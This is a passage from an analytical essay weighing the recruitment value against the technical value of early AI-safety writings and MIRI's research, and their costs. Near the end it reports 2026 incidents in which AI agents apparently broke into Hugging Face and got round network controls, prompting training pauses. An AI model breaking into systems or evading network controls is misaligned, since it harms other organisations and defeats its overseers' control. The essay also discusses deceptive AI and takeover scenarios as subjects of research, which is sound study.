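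Between five and eight FHI researchers estimated each ratio. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra year of work on the case where AI comes soon was about three times as valuable as one on the case where it comes later, even though the researchers thought AI was much less likely to come soon.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so anyone who increases the total done so far by 1 per cent also increases the future total by 1 per cent. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done. The median answer was that the "soon" problem had received a third as much work as the "later" one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so on this model work for the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates vary widely, since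 multiplying all the lowest answers in the first model gives about 0.1 and multiplying all the highest gives about 150.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord about the case where AI arrives later, and concluded that work on it was useful mainly for attracting attention and more researchers. The case where AI arrives soon favoured direct research, perhaps with firm assumptions about what kind of AI people would build. MIRI's mathematics fits neither recommendation well. It was direct research, but it was meant to be general and did not assume the kind of AI that came next.

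It now looks much more likely that AGI will arrive soon than it did to FHI's researchers in 2015. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll on when AGI would arrive. Their median answer was nine years, or about 2032, which is within Cotton-Barratt's 20 years. Ord's advice to put growth first was therefore riskier than it seemed in 2014, though research aimed at the wrong kind of machine would not have helped either.

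### Comparing a year of writing with a year of research

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of recruits. Suppose a year of writing brings five people into AI safety for eight years each, and half of them would have come anyway:

5 people × 8 years × 0.5 = 20 person-years

A year of early research is worth f × m years of later research, where f is the share of the work that is still useful after the paradigm change and m is the premium for doing it when few others are working on the problem. If f is 0.2 and m is 5, the research is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 person-year, and the writing is worth 20 times as much. Even if all the research remained useful, m would have to exceed 20 for the research to be worth more than the writing.

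Now suppose the year of writing recruits only 0.1 people. It yields 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 person-years, and the same research is worth two and a half times as much. The table gives the number of recruits a year at which writing and research are worth the same.

| Share still useful (f) | Early premium (m) | Value of a year of research | Recruits a year needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 person-years | 2.5 |
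| 0.5 | 4 | 2 person-years | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 person-year | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 person-years | 0.025 |

Five recruits a year beat the research in every row, while 0.1 recruits beat it only in the last.

Yudkowsky plausibly recruited about five people for each year he spent writing. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey suggests that about 110 people in a field of a thousand would name his writing among their strongest influences. He spent roughly eight years on the Sequences and HPMOR, which gives about 14 people per year. That is too high, because the 110 includes people influenced by his later essays, and an influence is not always the reason someone joined. If only a third of the 110 joined because of those two works, he still brought in between four and five people per year of writing.

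Yudkowsky was exceptional, though. If one writer in 50 recruits five people a year and the other 49 recruit nobody, the average is 0.1 recruits per writer per year. Both figures can therefore be right. Five applies to the famous author, and 0.1 applies to someone in 2008 who was choosing between writing essays and proving theorems without knowing whether anyone would read their work.

The comparison is biased against recruitment in two ways. It discounts recruits who would have joined the field anyway but doesn't discount research that someone else would have done. It also leaves out anyone the recruits bring in.

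On the other hand, the estimate counts every year of a recruit's work as fully useful. Many early recruits worked on the same mathematics that later lost much of its value. Suppose only a fifth of the five recruits' research from their first four years stays useful, and they then switch to something better. They add 5 × (4 × 0.2 + 4) × 0.5 = 12 person-years instead of 20. If they never switch, they add only 5 × 8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4. Recruitment is still worth more than the research, but its value falls by two-thirds, from 12 person-years to 4, if people can't change what they work on.

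### MIRI's verdicts on its own research

MIRI has given two accounts of its work during the years when the early writings were gaining readers. While fundraising in December 2025, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. But in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, then its new chief executive, wrote that from about 2006 to 2012 it had mainly tried to build communities, including the rationality community, before it turned to mathematics. His account fits the institute's 2011 plan better. On his account, the institute was also deliberately building a following during the period of the Sequences and the first years of LessWrong.

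The harshest verdict is on research that MIRI began in 2017, after the period of the early writings. Its researchers were looking for a new way to build AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The work had also moved too slowly for a field with a deadline.

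MIRI kept most of this research secret, so other people could not build on whatever parts of it worked. The research was also expensive by the standards of the early field. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, though some of that paid for other research. MIRI published some theory that year, such as Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism, a method of reasoning for when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

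The judgement on MIRI's older mathematical research came later and was milder. Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, since MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a long time. The Agent Foundations team, which had continued the mathematical work, left at the end of June 2024 to carry on independently. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work over the years" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results in the time available.

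A colleague at MIRI disagreed with the change in a note to Bourgon's post, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that it could use its experience with theory to help write safety standards. When the Agent Foundations team left, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to gain time would stop supporting research that could use it. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership wasn't hopeful enough about that research to keep paying for it, though he thought the research did more good than harm.

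MIRI is also pessimistic about other people's work. Bourgon wrote that most of the field was avoiding the central difficulties or working on something else, so by his standard research on trained models had not succeeded either. MIRI's verdicts are good evidence that its mathematics did not solve the problem it was meant to solve, but weaker evidence that the work was useless or that its researchers would have achieved more by experimenting on the small neural networks of 2013.

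### What other researchers thought of the theory

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study for the research organisation FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and reported what they thought the field had got wrong. Nine said it had relied too much on the theoretical arguments in the Sequences and *Superintelligence*. Four extended this criticism to the research itself, mostly the older work, and two of them criticised MIRI for depending on idealised models of an agent, such as AIXI.

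Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought research projects that used only theory had not worked well in the past, and he expected the same of the current ones. Ajeya Cotra criticised the secrecy because researchers who keep their results private get little feedback from people who think differently. She also suspected that impressive results would have been harder to keep secret.

Alex Turner, who admires HPMOR, disputed one of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom had warned that reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise its reward, so the machine may learn to seize control of the reward instead of doing what its makers want. Turner replied that some machines might turn out this way, but that this was not a basic property of reinforcement learning, and that only experiments could settle the question.

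Jamie Bernardi thought the whole picture of AI had changed. The early writers imagined an agent that reasoned its way to general intelligence from first principles, while modern systems get most of their ability from huge amounts of data. If such a system sought power, it might be because it had learned to do so from people, rather than because power is useful for almost any goal. This undermines the original argument but does not remove the danger it warned about. Seven of the experts still accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and only two explicitly rejected it.

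Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that researchers had little scope for experiments when they did much of the theory, because no highly capable general-purpose models existed yet. By the time of the interview he thought the best work was "all empirical". His defence shows that theory was a reasonable choice for a mathematician picking a project in 2013, but not that it produced anything lasting. He was also defending a former employer.

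The interviews alone aren't enough to judge MIRI fairly. McLean approached some of its staff, but none were available. He chose the experts partly for their differing opinions and partly because he could reach them, and all of them took the existential danger at least somewhat seriously. His counts are also minimums, because he did not discuss every subject with every expert.

### People who changed methods

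Hubinger moved from theory to trained models but kept working on deception, a question he and his students had studied in theory. As a researcher at MIRI in 2020, he compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and used computational complexity theory to study how much some of them could achieve. He also mentored two newcomers, one of whom, Mark Xu, wrote about whether ordinary training could produce a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals. Hubinger now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He told McLean that deception was the main danger to look for in AI systems, and that no one could fully rule it out without understanding a network's internal workings.

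Jan Leike, who began with theorems about AIXI, moved away from mathematical work more gradually. In 2020, while at DeepMind, he was still publishing it, including a paper with Stuart Armstrong of FHI on how an agent could manipulate the process by which it learns what to value. At OpenAI he co-headed the "superalignment" team, which aimed to solve alignment in four years. Fortune (2024) reported his resignation that May and his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His early theorems do not apply directly to a language model, but he brought his training and his interest in safety to each job.

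Neither man has named an early text as his way into the field, so their careers show that safety researchers can change methods, but not that readers of the early writings usually did. Nate Soares, whom the Sequences did recruit, turned from research to writing for the public. After leading MIRI's mathematical research and calling its successor a failure, he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025. Others stayed with theory. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had spent much of that year on the decision to close the Agent Foundations team and on looking for work, and that he was returning to his research without having secured funding.

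Effective altruism is a less encouraging precedent. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a critique of Wage's argument, complains that many recruits did not change their views when the movement's leaders did. The movement had told these recruits that they were there to help answer a question, but they had become set in their habits and objected when the leaders announced new priorities.

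A commenter called AGB replied that recruitment can be worthwhile even if most people refuse to change. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of work on one cause, and then a cause ten times as valuable turns up. If only a quarter of the recruits switch, they still supply half a year of work on the better cause, which is worth five years on the original one. With these numbers, recruitment is worthwhile if more than 5 per cent of the recruits switch. The critic admitted that this had changed his thinking on the point, but he still considered recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because it takes time away from thinking and makes recruiters more attached to whatever they tell other people.

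Recruits can also change their methods as the field changes. Hubinger and Leike were able to continue safety research after language models arrived, whereas someone has to find a use for a theorem about an idealised agent. But these two researchers are easy to find because they ended up in prominent jobs, and nobody has counted how many early theorists left the field.

### Recruitment, content or both

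Jaan Tallinn came close to saying that recruitment was the main value when he told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Singularity Institute's greatest contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Ord's argument leads to the same view, though he was advising people on what to do next, not judging what the early writers had achieved. One objection is that recruits are only as valuable as the work they do. If the early research was a dead end, the writings may have led talented people into it. But people can move to other research, as Hubinger and Leike did, so much of the value remains, though the years they spent on abandoned work are lost.

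Several people think the theory has lasting value. One is a reader of MIRI's newsletter who was helping the departing Agent Foundations team find a new home. He thought its kind of research was among the most likely sources of the progress people need, and wanted it to be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. But Soares and Yudkowsky, who founded and sponsored the team and knew its work well, stopped paying for it. The theory's defenders can answer that the two men gave up because time was short, so the mathematics could still prove useful if governments slowed AI development. But its value would then depend on a slowdown that may never happen, while someone who joined in 2012 and now tests language models is already useful.

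The case that the technical content had lasting value is stronger if it includes concepts as well as theorems. Bernardi told McLean that stories about an AI takeover had led people to test for dangers that safety standards would otherwise have left out. Those tests apply to trained models, although the stories were originally about imagined agents. The idea that a capable system might seek power or deceive its makers has therefore survived the paradigm change much better than the mathematics has.

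The same idea also brought in many of the recruits, so some of the credit can't be divided between recruitment and technical content. Ord made this point about research in general. He thought a movement would struggle to survive if its subject stayed too abstract for long, and that early research could earn a subject enough academic credibility to attract many more people. Soares is an example, since the Sequences won him over and MIRI's technical problems then gave him something to work on. Without research to offer, MIRI would have found it harder to test and employ someone like him.

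HPMOR seems to be a counterexample, since it contains almost no AI but still attracted readers. Its admirers would answer that it led them to the Sequences, where they found the argument. Turner's case is harder to explain this way, because he still praises the novel and works on AI safety but rejects much of the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover. He, at least, has kept more of the lessons in reasoning than of the conclusions Yudkowsky hoped readers would draw from them.

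The recruitment value and the technical value therefore can't be separated for the central argument and its vocabulary, but they can be for some of the other work by the early researchers and their successors. MIRI's secret research after 2017 is the clearest example. Few outsiders could read it, so it could hardly persuade anyone to join the field or give people who joined anything to use.

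## What did recruiting this way cost?

Some people who read the early writings went on to build AI instead of working to make it safe, and they may have done more harm than the safety researchers did good. Critics also complain that Yudkowsky's manner put off machine-learning researchers, and that those who did join came from a narrow group and shared its assumptions. The most serious of these harms is that the writings helped start AI companies, and MIRI's leaders partly admit this.

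### Speeding up AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) describe two effects of MIRI's work that they "now regard with ambivalence or regret". One is the introduction that led to Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind. The other is that Yudkowsky was, according to Sam Altman, critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They state the introduction as a fact but are less sure about Altman's claim. They add in a footnote that, if the claim is true, it happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was a terrible idea. "Ambivalence or regret" doesn't commit them to wishing that MIRI had held no conferences or published nothing.

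They describe MIRI's warnings as the ones people had to dismiss if they wanted to build truly intelligent machines. On this account, the early writings were an obstacle that the founders of AI companies got past. A *Book review* in Transformer, an AI news publication, argues that the warnings had the opposite effect and proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Anyone who believes that a machine could be powerful enough to end humanity also has a reason to think it could be worth building. The same founder could have reacted in both ways, by taking the power seriously and deciding that the danger was manageable.

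Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, makes a more specific charge. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he criticises MIRI's plan, as of about 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself. He argues that the plan predictably inspired DeepMind, OpenAI and others to join a race, and made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and money. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so the 2013 version of the plan can't have inspired its founding. But Yudkowsky had been writing about how to create a Friendly AI since 2001, so the charge could still apply to an earlier version.

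Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Dai had conflated the decision to try to build a Friendly AI with the decision to tell people loudly that superintelligence was coming. Byrnes doubted that the first had sped anything up. He guessed that Demis Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group, since DeepMind chose a very different technical approach. He thought the case that publicity had brought dangerous AI closer was much stronger, though publicity had also helped create the field of alignment. He had mixed feelings about the result, but leaned towards publicity on principle, because people whose lives are at risk should normally be told. He said about a quarter of his comment was devil's advocacy.

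The early writings were mostly publicity, so his distinction doesn't clear them of blame. It does suggest that the harm and the recruitment had the same cause. An essay that could persuade a programmer to spend his life on AI safety could also persuade an investor that AI was about to become important, and its author couldn't control who read it.

The size of the harm is very uncertain because both laboratories might have found other backers within a few years. But a few people could do more harm than many recruits do good. Suppose five people enter AI because of the early writings, four to work on safety and one to make AI more capable. The group does more harm than good if that one person does more than four times as much harm as each of the others does good. An ordinary engineer probably wouldn't do that much harm, but the founder of a large laboratory easily could.

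In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka writes that a large part of LessWrong's effect will come from a very small number of decision-makers who learned something important there. He also judges that the negative effects of his wider community are "of comparable magnitude to the positive effects, with unclear overall sign". He was asking for about $3 million at the time, and the admission helped his case because he went on to say that his own organisation had reduced the harm and produced much of the good. That makes the admission less credible than it first looks, even though few fundraisers volunteer that their movement may have done net harm.

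Habryka didn't break the harm down, so some of it may have nothing to do with AI companies. He may well have been counting the collapse of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading donor to effective altruism. He also gave no numbers. If the good and the harm were each about 100 units, and each estimate could be off by 20, the net effect could be anywhere from 40 units of harm to 40 units of good.

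### Would other companies have been worse?

Someone would probably have built advanced AI anyway, and defenders of the early writings argue that it is better for people who know the dangers to be in the lead. One defender wrote that he had expected AGI to come from finance, or from companies such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook that cared only about profit. He thought it was clearly better to have OpenAI and DeepMind leading, and he credited Yudkowsky with that.

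What happened to DeepMind and OpenAI weakens this reply. Google bought DeepMind, and Microsoft made a deal with OpenAI, so two of the three companies the defender had feared gained large stakes in the laboratories meant to be the alternative. The founders may still have made Google and Microsoft more careful, and DeepMind's conditions on its sale are some evidence of that.

A second careful company can also make the first one less careful. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. Once OpenAI became a close competitor, DeepMind would lose its lead if it paused. OpenAI was also sharing its results, which made it easier for less careful groups to catch up. The essay concedes that both companies had put resources into safety research, but argues that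 good intentions at each company don't make them cautious when both are afraid of coming second.

Companies whose founders knew the argument should be readier to stop when something goes wrong. Events in 2026 offer a partial test, as both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work that year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after finding that a swarm of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got round its network controls, it said it would pause all other training of its most capable models. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking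 abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses fit the claim that the laboratories take danger seriously. But they all came in a year when the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and a company that worried only about lawsuits and its reputation might also have paused. The pauses also covered only particular kinds of work, and a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing the lead for good.

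More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" the same year. That is about as many people as worked in the whole AI safety field in 2025, and many of those people worked outside the companies. Unless the field had grown very quickly, many of the signatories must have worked on something other than safety, so concern about the pace of AI had probably spread well beyond safety teams.

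There is no good evidence that readers of the early writings were behind the letter or the pauses. Signing the letter doesn't show what someone has read, and by 2026 an employee could have become worried because of Geoffrey Hinton, an online course or something that happened at work. The clearest links are through the companies' leaders, since Altman and Dario Amodei both knew the argument before they founded their companies. Better evidence would require asking the signatories what first made them concerned, or finding out who inside the companies argued for the pauses.

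### Putting off machine-learning researchers

In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote a recruitment page, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", that was partly meant to scare people away. A seed AI is a program that can improve itself. He wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he wouldn't permanently disqualify someone for having one. He also wrote that the right candidates wouldn't need to read the whole page, because a hint would be enough.

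Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist, came across the page years later through a machine-learning researcher who thought it was obviously written by a crank. The researcher disliked Yudkowsky and everything associated with him, including effective altruism. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), Kaufman says he first took the page for a parody. He asked Yudkowsky whether he would now retract it. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said he felt more like a scientist looking back at an old paper whose conclusions were out of date.

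This is only one researcher, and many of the others Kaufman talked to didn't know that anyone was trying to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Showing that the style put researchers off would require examples of people who read the early writings and turned away because of them, but most of the evidence is about people who had never read them.

Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI researchers have this limitation, since most of the researchers had never heard of AI alignment. After hearing the argument, some thought the problem was important and wanted to work on it, or had already tried to. Others felt unqualified or wanted to see more literature first, and some gave the argument no credence at all, but none of these responses is a complaint about Yudkowsky's manner.

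*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports Gates's observation that machine-learning researchers prefer texts written by and for their peers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. The Sequences were nearly the opposite. Yudkowsky had no degree in the subject, wrote for the general public, and covered evolution and the theory of knowledge before AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety as a doctoral student, also found that papers already accepted by academics were the best thing to send them. He advised people to explain the subject rather than push for agreement.

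Severin Field surveyed 111 people in AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and two-thirds of those were academics. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
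|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (safety) | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence (safety) | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight (safety) | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (machine learning) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (machine learning) | 41% | 44% |
| The alignment problem (safety) | 33% | 30% |

The two least familiar ideas come from the early writings. Instrumental convergence is one of the two claims in Bostrom's 2012 paper. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, was only slightly better known, although it entered the field through a machine-learning paper in 2016. Specialised terms are often unfamiliar outside their own subfield, and more than 40 per cent of the respondents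 knew little or nothing about two standard ideas from machine learning.

Field writes in his summary that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so the figures in the table are a better guide. Even those may be too favourable to the early writings, since people who already cared about AI safety were probably more willing to fill in the questionnaire, and about a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety.

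The respondents least familiar with the safety ideas were also the least worried. Field concluded that advocates should begin by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, but the lack of concern could have come first, because people who think the risk is silly have less reason to learn its vocabulary. Either way, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many experts thought the subject mattered without having learned Bostrom and Yudkowsky's terms for it.

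Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts to read and asked for their opinions before and after. The texts were by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a journalist at WIRED. The experiment could have tested the charge about style if one group had read a passage from the Sequences, another had read the same argument in the style of a conference paper, and Field had compared the results.

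Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey provides the best evidence that the early writers' circle annoyed people who knew it well. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents disliked rationalist influences more often than other influences, and more often said that rationalist influences had made them less effective. The survey probably understates the dislike, because it missed anyone the rationalists had driven away completely.

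Some of the damage may have come from the readers rather than the texts. Andrew Critch, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and had worked at MIRI, wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that he regretted not objecting sooner to the way people treated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who rejects the case for AI risk. Critch didn't think he had been rude to LeCun, but he worried that similar treatment of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would make honest discussion with their companies harder.

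Yudkowsky's admirers can answer that a more conventional style would have lost the readers he attracted. Nate Soares was won over by patient digressions that a machine-learning researcher might have found maddening. Readers were similarly divided over the prose of the 2025 book. Transformer's reviewer called it "unbearably smug and self-satisfied", but a reader replied in the comments that he found it quite readable, though as a veteran of the Sequences he was perhaps used to it.

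Style also can't be the whole explanation. Most AI researchers were unimpressed by *Superintelligence*, a much more academic work, and in 2014 even a politer or more technical book would have described machines that seemed far too distant to worry about. The style probably kept some capable people out of the field, especially those who might have listened to Russell. Nobody can say how many, because the surveys reached only researchers who had never heard of the subject and people who had joined despite the style.

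### A narrow group with shared assumptions

The best-known attack on the community's origins is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the discriminatory attitudes of that tradition are still common among people trying to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

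They are right that the movements are connected, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of the Extropians' circle. The claim about eugenics also has some support. Dai once proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who could work on AI safety as adults while others tried to delay AI. In the comments on his 2025 post, one reader calls such methods "eugenics" and complains that the idea doesn't catch on because it makes people's grandmothers gasp.

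But Dai suggested this as an alternative to building AI quickly, so it is poor evidence that eugenic ideals drive the race to AGI. Others in the community disagreed with him. Byrnes pointed out that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and he expected that having more of them would speed up both.

In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that anyone who looks only at people can find a reason to dismiss every source, such as that academics are out of touch, companies want publicity or charities want donations. They argue that one has to think about AI to learn whether it is dangerous. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the argument for AI risk must be false because of where it came from. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio reached a similar conclusion without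 having belonged to the group.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and they urge researchers to build tools for particular tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence with present methods. Putting people who want AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it under one label obscures the disagreement that matters most for policy.

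The available figures describe a narrow group. In Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of effective altruists, 76 per cent of respondents were white and 71 per cent male. That survey covers the whole movement, not just people who work on AI, and a fair comparison would be with machine learning, which is also mostly male. Open Philanthropy's survey from the same year is closer to the subject. Rose found that university groups accounted for 65 to 75 per cent of the total impact that local effective altruism groups had on his respondents, and that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40 to 55 per cent. Part of this comes from how Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, since its advisers were likely to know people from the same places. Rose suggested that groups at Princeton and MIT could do much more, but they would reach much the same kind of student.

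The recruits were also young, and 9 per cent had first encountered these ideas at 16 or younger. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age for them to do so. People who adopt ideas that early, from the same few authors, may be slow to notice what those authors missed.

Dai thinks this happened with MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. He argues that people could have seen in 2013 that the plan was bad even if alignment turned out to be easy. It relied on MIRI's untested philosophy of values. A small team could never have been sure that it had found every hidden problem, and success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. Dai thinks so few people said this partly because many people deferred to Yudkowsky, who preferred working on AI to making people more intelligent. Another commenter remembered several conversations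 in which people assumed that MIRI was already working on making people more intelligent, which it was not.

Others remembered less conformity. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, said their plan had always been to make technical progress, build a public field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. After rereading the old discussions, he accepted that there had been a real dispute about strategy and that some of the rejected options now looked better, but he noted that Yudkowsky had allowed for them at the time. Byrnes thought Dai's objections would apply to any project that built superintelligence, including a large international one.

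The agreement is weaker still among people who work on AI risk today. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, most researchers who fear an AI takeover disagree with MIRI in important ways and are much less convinced that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity. Even *AI 2027*, a relatively extreme forecast, predicts that several competing systems will grow more capable over years, which would give people many chances to notice and respond.

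Habryka argues that the community's unusual interests have been an advantage. He lists subjects that LessWrong took seriously before most people did, including deep learning, the COVID pandemic and the failure of many published experiments to replicate, and he notes that some readers grew rich by acting on what they had learned. He chose these examples himself and doesn't list what the forum got wrong or noticed late. He also concedes that it has some flame wars and tribal behaviour. A group that shares unusual assumptions can notice one danger early and miss another, and the people best placed to see what it missed are often those who never joined.
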